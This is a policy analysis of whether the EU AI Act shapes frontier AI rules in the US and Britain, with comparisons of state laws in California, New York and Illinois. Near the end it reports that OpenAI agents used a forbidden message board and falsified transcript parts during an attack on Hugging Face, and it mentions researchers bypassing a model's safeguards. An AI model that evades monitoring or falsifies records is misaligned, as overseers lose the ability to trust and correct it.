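Withholding a new model everywhere puts up to $3.3 billion at risk. The actual losses would be smaller because customers would keep paying for the old model, but the difference between withholding the new one everywhere and withholding it only in Europe explains why companies delay a launch in Europe and go ahead elsewhere.

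The US government could change the result in either direction. If it pressed the Commission to drop cases, and the chance of a maximum fine fell to one in four, the expected fine would be only $0.3 billion. It could also forbid the company to sell a model in Europe, and the company would then lose the model's European revenue even if it was willing to follow EU law.

### The American order of June 2026

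That last possibility had become real by the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to restrict foreign access to both.

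Reports differ on whom the order covered. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) wrote that Washington had cut off all foreign nations, while CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) said the government had ordered both models offline worldwide. According to Anthropic's more precise *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It therefore did not apply to Americans in Europe.

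Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it went further than the order required and switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the export controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and that Fable 5 came back the next day. Other accounts range from two weeks (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) to nearly three (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 returned in stages. The government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners when the controls ended.

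This is a case of non-divisibility, though it extended the reach of a rule from Washington, not Brussels. A rule about foreigners became a rule for everyone because the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. But an EU rule would usually depend on where customers are, which companies can check much more easily than nationality. Anthropic also had no notice. Two weeks later it could serve approved American organisations separately, which supports Bradford's warning that technical barriers to dividing a market may not last.

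How the dispute ended matters more for safety advocates. The government had acted because Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide with the classifier, which also blocked more harmless requests.

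One government's safety demand changed a frontier product for everybody, even though a filter is technically easy to limit to one region. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the change was probably not worth much. But the Commerce Department got it in under three weeks with a private letter, while the European Commission had not publicly demanded a change to any model by early December.

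In its post, Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models. OpenAI didn't wait for a court to answer those questions before agreeing to the government's request that it first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

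The immediate damage to Europe was small, because customers lost a model that had been on sale for three days and could go back to Anthropic's older ones. The precedent is more worrying. If European hospitals or banks had spent a year building on Fable 5, the same letter would have left them looking for a replacement overnight. No power in the AI Act would have helped, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe but can't make Washington let the company supply one.

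### Five months to test Mythos

The EU's difficulties with Anthropic's models began before the order. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it could outperform most people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test it, but Anthropic limited access to a select group. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted in May that the White House was concerned about sharing Mythos more widely. OpenAI had given EU authorities its own cybersecurity model a few days earlier.

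European politicians then put pressure on Anthropic. Thirty members of Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would secure access if necessary once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

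Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides were still working out terms when the American order arrived. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, five months after the announcement and more than three months after the offer.

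Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the delay Washington caused. The order lasted 18 days, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain after it ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The EU's own arrangements also took time. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, about a week after its release on 3 September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports.

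Access came five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the AI Act may have helped, but the Commission hasn't said whether its new powers made any difference. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Clubic calls the access one of the first practical applications of Article 55, which is doubtful because that article sets duties for developers. The power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92 and belongs to the AI Office, not to ENISA.

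Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and a much smaller market than the EU. Early access seems to have depended more on a working relationship with the developer than on legal power. That relationship had limits, however. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Business Standard, neither did the British institute.

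The Commission may have a stronger legal claim than these negotiations suggest. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. In an Article 92 evaluation of Fable 5, the AI Office could ask for the version with the fewest safeguards, which would be close to Mythos 5. Anthropic might answer that Mythos 5 is a separate, restricted product. The Commission's claim would be much weaker for a model that no European customer can buy, so a developer that withholds its most dangerous model from Europe may also keep it away from European testers.

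An anonymous EU official admitted to AFP, in a report published by The New Indian Express, that the problem with access could arise again. The official thought Europe would have more influence over AI safety if it built its own technology, and Benifei called for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Charles Mok of Stanford argues more broadly in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for earlier digital services, partly because governments now use subsidies and export controls to compete.

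European models would protect customers against another sudden cut-off, and having several successful developers would make Europe less dependent on Washington. But safety advocates could find regulation harder to secure, as the French and German resistance of 2023 suggests, because European governments would have more companies to protect from Article 55.

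## The AI Act as a warning in American and British debates

A European rule that changes nothing in a Californian laboratory could still do harm if it made safety laws harder to pass in Washington or London. Leicht thinks this is already happening, because opponents can call any proposal "European-style". In the worked example, the enforcement campaign stops being worthwhile once it cuts the chance of a good American law by

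0.084B ÷ 2B = 0.042

or about four percentage points, so even a small backlash could matter. American politicians do often use Europe as a warning. But they have mostly attacked other European laws or the AI Act's high-risk rules, and nobody has shown that the comparison cost a frontier safety bill the votes it needed.

### What the American critics attacked

The best-known attack came on 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that", according to CBS News. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that he accused the Digital Services Act of making companies police "so-called misinformation". IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage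 at AI Action Summit* reports that he blamed the GDPR's "endless legal compliance costs" for driving smaller companies out of Europe. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reports that he also criticised the AI Act, but the passages that other reporters quoted concern the two older laws.

Vance also said he had not come to talk about AI safety, which he described as the title of a conference a couple of years earlier. He meant the summit Britain hosted in 2023, which produced no binding rules. Safety advocates had good reason to dislike the remark, but it had little to do with EU law. The same day, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, summed up the speech as a rejection of "European-style" regulation. In that summary, a complaint about content moderation and privacy became a complaint about AI rules in general.

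Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and later its chairman, had gone further three months earlier. In a letter of 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked the attorney general to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, Markus Anderljung's organisation. Cruz argued that it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in America for a foreign principal to disclose it.

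Cruz listed the Centre's work that he considered political. It had commented on federal consultations and spoken at a Senate forum, and he thought it had helped shape draft federal guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It was also about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute on developers' safety frameworks. Cruz called the institute Britain's AI regulator, though it has no regulatory powers.

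This is the clearest case of what Leicht describes. Cruz, an influential politician, accused a named safety organisation of helping to bring European rules to America, and much of the work he objected to was about frontier models. He also quoted the part of the AI Act's preamble that describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models, so he was attacking the frontier rules. He complained that the rules would let governments censor speech, and picked out harm to "democratic processes" and the spread of false or discriminatory content. He left out the major accidents, threats to public health, weapons and loss of control that the same passage lists.

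Manipulation is the risk that the Code of Practice most clearly led developers to add to their frameworks, and it is also the easiest to portray as government control of speech. Advocates who draft American bills would give a critic like Cruz much less to quote if they covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

But most of the letter is about Britain and the Biden administration. Cruz objected to an American agreement with Britain on evaluating AI models, and to a Council of Europe treaty that the administration had signed. The Centre is a British organisation that works with a British government institute, so he could have made the same accusation against it even if the EU had never passed the AI Act.

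Two days after the Paris speech, Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later wrote with Leicht, warned that Vance might have the facts wrong. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) wrote that more than a dozen states were working on laws strikingly similar to the AI Act. These bills against algorithmic discrimination would make companies write risk management plans and impact assessments before using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or education.

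The bills resembled the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and none of Ball's examples concerns the duties on frontier developers. He estimated the bills' cost from a CEPS forecast for the AI Act, which put compliance at 5 to 15 per cent of a company's AI spending, and at most 17 per cent. He thought the American versions could be worse in some ways because nearly all exposed developers to negligence lawsuits.

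Ball also suggested how the European ideas had reached state legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that nearly all the large technology companies help to fund, ran a working group on AI for state legislators. Nearly every legislator on its steering committee had introduced a discrimination bill, and the bills often used identical language. The Forum denied coordinating them, and Ball admitted that nobody could say who had led the effort. If he is right, this was a de jure Brussels effect that happened without the lobbying by exporters that Bradford describes. It would also mean that more American state legislators than foreign governments had imitated the high-risk rules, though only Colorado had passed such a law when Ball wrote.

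By May 2025 the comparison with Europe had become routine in Congress, where Republicans wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. At a Senate hearing, Cruz asked four witnesses, including Sam Altman, what would follow from an "EU-style heavy-handed regulatory approach". He later said in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four had agreed it would be disastrous. In his question, Cruz named no provision of any law, and few witnesses would defend an approach the chairman had already called heavy-handed. The trade association NetChoice also urged Congress not to copy "Europe's heavy-handed regulatory approach".

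Later that month Adam Thierer of R Street told a House hearing that American developers risked being squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" of state laws. Gross (2025), in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, reports that Thierer expected America to lose its lead in AI if it adopted policies like the Act's. Gross also describes the Act's duties on developers, such as supplying technical documentation and summaries of training data. These are closer to the frontier rules than anything Vance mentioned, but they are the transparency duties in Article 53, not the testing and security duties in Article 55.

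Despite the warnings, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Senators had many reasons for that vote, but nearly every Republican chose to let the states keep legislating.

### A Virginian bill and a Californian one

Virginia's House Bill 2094 was one of the bills on Ball's list. It passed the state senate by only 21 votes to 19 in February 2025, and R Street attacked it for building on the EU's "failed regulatory model". CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, compared it with the AI Act in detail:

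| | AI Act | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 90,000 words | 6,000 words |
| High-risk uses | More than 40, plus 20 types of product | 9 |
| Duties for developers of high-risk systems | 19 | 2 |
| Duties for organisations that use them | 4 | 3 |
| Minor tasks that don't count as high-risk | 4 | The same 4 |
| Fines for breaking the high-risk rules | Up to €15 million | $1,000 to $10,000 |

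The drafters copied the Act's four exclusions almost word for word, along with the main elements of its definition of a general-purpose AI model and much of its rule on labelling AI-generated content. But they put more of the work of complying on the schools and small companies that would use AI, while the EU put most of it on developers. Although the bill defined general-purpose models, its obligations applied only to high-risk systems, so it had no equivalent of Article 55.

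Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), his statement, does not mention Europe. He said the bill would put an "especially onerous burden" on small firms without large legal departments, that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy, and that Virginia had worked hard to attract start-ups. The comparison with Europe may still have influenced him, but R Street had given him the argument, and he could easily have used it if he had thought it would persuade Virginians.

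CSIS attributes the veto partly to a Republican majority in the state legislature, which is wrong because Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers. Its other explanation, the Trump administration's hostility to regulation, is plausible. Consumer groups disliked the bill too. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) says it had so many loopholes that it would hardly have protected anyone. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy (2025).

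California's SB 53, by contrast, became law. The state senate first passed it by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That vote is little evidence of support for frontier rules, because the bill then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Legislators added the duties on frontier developers that summer, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with those duties on 29 September 2025. The final law covers much the same companies and dangers as the EU's frontier rules, which makes it much closer to Article 55 than the Virginian bill was. OpenAI now uses one governance document for both laws. A bill can evidently resemble the EU's frontier rules and still pass, at least in California.

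The comparison can't isolate the effect of the European label, because California is much more Democratic than Virginia and the bills had different purposes. Californian frontier bills can fail too; O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024. The number of businesses affected probably mattered more than any resemblance to European law. Youngkin's main objection, that small firms can't afford the paperwork, hardly applies to a law that covers a few of the world's richest AI companies.

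### Whether the Act created opponents

The Senate Commerce Committee's statement *Sen. Cruz* shows that Cruz opposed AI regulation while the EU was still "charging toward" it. He said that Congress understood so little about AI that regulating it would do more harm than good, and that existing laws on credit reporting and civil rights already applied to many of its uses. He used Europe as an illustration, but neither objection depended on it.

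His favourite European example concerns the early internet rather than AI, so he could still use it if the AI Act were repealed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and EU economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 per cent larger. He credits shale gas and oil for part of the difference and blames the rest on Europe's decision to require prior approval in the internet's early days.

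Ball had also attacked the state discrimination bills before he connected them with Brussels. *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI*, which he wrote before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, traced the bills to the AI Risk Management Framework, an American government document that he thought paid too much attention to diversity. He was already warning that America could end up with a worse regime than the EU's. But he attributed the bills mainly to American causes, and he could have kept opposing them without mentioning the AI Act.

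The best evidence that the label itself does some damage comes from Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant. He told Gross that lawmakers in both parties say they don't want another country's laws to decide American rules. This objection differs from ordinary opposition to regulation because it could put off a Democrat who would otherwise support a safety bill. But this is only one consultant's impression, and Le also thought European ideas might have a place in the American debate.

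The Act seems mostly to have given opponents a convenient name for what they already disliked. Safety proposals may also have lost a few potential supporters because of it, and those are the people who matter for Leicht's argument. Nobody appears to have published a poll or an experiment showing how many there are.

An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe the same frontier safety bill to two random groups of voters and tell only one group that it resembles an EU law. Suppose that 60 per cent of the first group support the bill, and that the European label reduces this to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

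7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530 people

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that chance and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Many advocacy organisations could afford a survey of about 3,000 people. It would measure what voters think, and a five-point drop among voters doesn't mean a five-point drop in a bill's chance of passing. A similar experiment with legislators' staff would be more useful but harder to arrange. Until someone tries one of them, the backlash in the worked example could be on either side of the four-point limit.

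### Americans who cited the European rules with approval

OpenAI has used the EU's frontier rules as an argument in its own favour. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, wrote the company's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. He asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. According to PYMNTS, he wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

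OpenAI had an obvious motive, since it had already decided to sign the Code and the proposal could have spared it a second set of rules. Even so, Lehane must have thought that a European code would sound respectable to a Democratic governor. Only three months earlier, Altman had been one of the witnesses who, by Cruz's account, called EU-style regulation disastrous. OpenAI's attitude to European rules seems to depend a good deal on its audience and the alternative.

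Elected American officials who praise the frontier rules are harder to find. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended Europe at the House hearing where Thierer spoke. She said it was "false and disingenuous" to blame regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology firms, and pointed instead to America's investment in science, its immigration and bankruptcy laws, and its tolerance of risk. She also thought Americans would be wise to study how the EU protects consumers online. Her praise was about as vague as Cruz's criticism, and would do little to help someone draft a law on biological weapons risk.

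The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to ask California in late August to add rules to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's Lehane also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

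A year earlier Lehane had offered the European Code as a way to satisfy California. Now he was asking for stronger American rules, citing how capable the models had become and how open-source competitors, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading companies. These arguments don't depend on a European precedent. The incidents have given Americans their own reasons to regulate frontier developers, but there is little sign so far that they have changed the AI Act's popularity in America.

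### Britain's missing bill

British ministers have long presented their approach as lighter than the EU's. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government left AI to existing regulators and said it would not rush to legislate. Labour then won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, a group close to the one Article 55 covers. But in January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would go its own way and test AI before regulating it. A month later Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's final statement, which more than 60 countries signed, including China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration presses AI agenda at odds with Europe's*. The statement was a declaration of principles, so the refusals are weak evidence of either government's view of the AI Act.

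The promised bill has still not appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that they now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright. A government update on AI dated 7 September 2026 listed no frontier bill.

If the first report was right, ministers were more worried about annoying Washington than about appearing to copy the EU. A bill regulating a handful of frontier developers would apply almost entirely to American-owned companies, so the Trump administration could have objected to it even if the EU had never legislated. The delay therefore supports Leicht's view that other governments fear American retaliation, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI Act has discredited safety rules in Britain.

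On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The proposal is broader than Labour's of 2024 and closer in form to the AI Act, a resemblance that evidently did not deter the committee. But a comprehensive bill would affect many more businesses and probably attract the objections about small firms that Youngkin raised in Virginia. British advocates who mainly want duties on frontier developers might do better to ask for the bill Labour first promised.

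## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day as New York's law, but its main duties begin a year later. Advocates who work on the EU's AI Act could work on these laws instead. Leicht was referring to California's law when he doubted that the EU had added much.

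### Who the laws cover

The three states use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under Article 55 but under none of the state laws. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

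A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no sales would therefore escape most of the rules. It would still have to publish basic facts about its model, such as the release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so it could neglect even these duties with little risk.

The laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Thirty separate attacks by runaway agents that each caused $50 million of damage would total $1.5 billion,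 but no single attack would reach the threshold. The definition does not include manipulation or fundamental rights.

### From California to Illinois

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models the company uses internally.

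The company chooses its own thresholds, as under the Code, but breaking a published promise is a violation. If a company promises outside testing for biological risks before every release and then skips it for one model, California's attorney general can sue. If the company deletes the promise before skipping the tests, and publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days, it has probably broken no rule.

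A large developer must also

- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
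- refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill, available in CalMatters' Digital Democracy bill history, required annual outside audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also made late changes that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public reports. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

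New York's law went through the same process more abruptly. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But she signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the bill's text with one very close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical.

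The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, doesn't require audits and has no whistleblower section, but is otherwise a little tougher than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers at their expense, and it can add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature.

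Illinois followed in early July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which combines New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties with California's whistleblower rules. It also requires the annual audit that both other states had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor, show it the unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

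The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not check whether a model is dangerous, so a company that carefully follows a lax framework should pass. The audit is still useful because otherwise nobody outside the company would know whether it had skipped a test it promised to run.

Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New* (2026) that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Two California measures of September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern outside checks of this kind. The original 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve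 private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Neither original version required developers to undergo an audit.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
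| Safety framework | Sent unredacted to the AI Office (Code) | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions, from 2028 |
| External evaluation or audit | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions (Code) | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
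| Whistleblowers | Confidential reporting tool at the AI Office | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No rules in this law | Same as California |
| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
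| Regulator's staff | 125 to 140 in the AI Office, 36 of them evaluating frontier models | No number in the law | No number in the law; developers pay | No number in the law; developers pay |

### What the EU adds to SB 53

The EU adds very little for the public. California makes companies publish their frameworks and risk summaries, while the EU's Code requires public summaries only when they are necessary. Leicht was right if he was thinking of what an outside researcher can read.

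Regulators learn much more under EU law than under California's SB 53. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and detailed model reports, can demand further documents, and can test a model itself. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives summaries and incident reports but has no power under SB 53 to test models.

The largest difference is in what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate. The developer with a revenue of $40 billion from the earlier example earns California's maximum penalty in

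$1 million ÷ ($40 billion ÷ 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.22 hours

or about 13 minutes. The maximum EU fine, $1.2 billion, is 11 days of its revenue. The Commission can also take the model off the European market. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, which sounds similar, but the statement is mostly about ownership and contact details. A company that failed to file one would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

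Leicht described the gain from the EU rules as greater transparency, but the comparison with the state laws suggests that the EU rules' main advantages are external testing and the power to punish. The Commission hasn't yet used its stronger powers, though, and if it never does, his low estimate of the gain will look about right. Illinois will also narrow the gap between state and EU rules from 2028, since its audits will cover the same companies.

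SB 53 goes further than EU law on models a company never sells. It applies once a developer has started to train a frontier model, and the developer's framework must cover models that get around oversight during internal use. A Californian developer can't avoid these rules by keeping its best model in-house, though it may be able to avoid the AI Act's rules that way.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of both EU law and California's SB 53. Under EU law, the main doubt was whether the duties covered OpenAI's internal research model. SB 53 probably covered the model, if its training passed 10^26 operations, but may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived OpenAI to escape controls or monitoring. The deception would also have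 to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents used a forbidden message board and falsified parts of some transcripts, so this category might fit. The company could reply that the increase in catastrophic risk was too small. As one of the late cuts, legislators had narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't depend on an injury, so in this respect the EU rule is better suited to early warning.

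### Copying in several directions

The state laws closely resemble the EU's frontier rules, but most of the resemblance could come from shared sources rather than a Brussels effect. SB 53's findings credit a Californian working group on frontier models and leading developers' existing voluntary frameworks. The Code drew on the same company frameworks. The threshold of 10^26 also has an American precedent in Biden's executive order.

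In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat the Code's signatories as compliant. This was the clearest attempt to bring the Code itself into American law, but California did not agree. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent standard for incident reporting, but only a federal one.

On 4 February 2026 State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill cites Article 56, the basis for the Code.

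This was a strange Brussels effect, because a company could have used strict European rules to get protection from American lawsuits. Safety advocates would have had good reason to worry about this. SB 315, which Illinois enacted five months later, recognises only federal equivalents that include comparable outside audits.

Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam offers a different account of how such laws spread. His paper *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written before SB 53 became law, applies the theory of "experimentalist governance" developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In their theory, several governments face the same problem, but none knows the best solution or can set rules for the others. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies what seems to work. Their rules may converge, or stay different because conditions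 differ. Crum places experimentalist governance on a spectrum that has the Brussels effect at one extreme.

He thinks experimentalism fits AI better for several reasons. The EU could build on decades of privacy law when it regulated online privacy, but the risks of AI are far more uncertain. Companies may also want some regulation, because customers won't trust their products otherwise. The AI market may turn out less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. And much of the Act sets procedures but leaves their content to be decided later, which makes it a poor template but leaves room for ideas from abroad.

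If Crum is right, rules should spread piecemeal and in several directions, and lawmakers should change them when they see results. The first prediction fits the evidence well. Californian companies influenced the Code, which probably influenced their frameworks. New York adopted California's text but kept a shorter deadline, and Illinois chose provisions from both. No state adopted the whole European package.

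So far the states have mostly copied each other's wording, and there is much less sign that they are learning from results. New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before California had published any evidence on whether it worked, since California's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027. Hochul said her concern was vague drafting, and Illinois revived a requirement that neither of the other states had tried.

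Crum's theory therefore describes the behaviour of governments better than Bradford's does, at least for frontier rules, though Bradford's is still the better description of how companies behave. OpenAI wrote a framework covering manipulation, a risk that SB 53 leaves out, even though no American legislature had adopted the Code.

A better test of Crum's view will come when regulators have some experience. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking account of thresholds in international standards. New York's new office will start recommending changes in 2028, the same year as the first formal review of the AI Act. Regulators would be learning in Crum's sense if California then lowered its threshold because European cases showed that smaller models are dangerous, or if the EU adopted a rule on internal use because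 California's had worked.

### Home jurisdiction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. The state can regulate how they train and use models even before they sell anything, and its courts can enforce judgments against them. Most of the employees whom SB 53 protects also live there. The EU's leverage over these companies comes mainly from their desire for European customers.

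New York and Illinois depend more on their markets for influence. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply if it served customers in Manhattan. This is close to the Brussels effect on a smaller scale, and it makes leaving California less attractive. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

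But Congress can override all three laws. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, and SB 53 explicitly doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress could pre-empt the state laws with a single paragraph in a much larger bill. It can't repeal the EU's AI Act, though the US government can threaten the EU with tariffs over it.

### Federal attempts to pre-empt the states

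The Senate ended the first serious attempt to stop states from regulating AI by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. Such an order can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws, but only Congress or a court can displace them. According to the National Law Review, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

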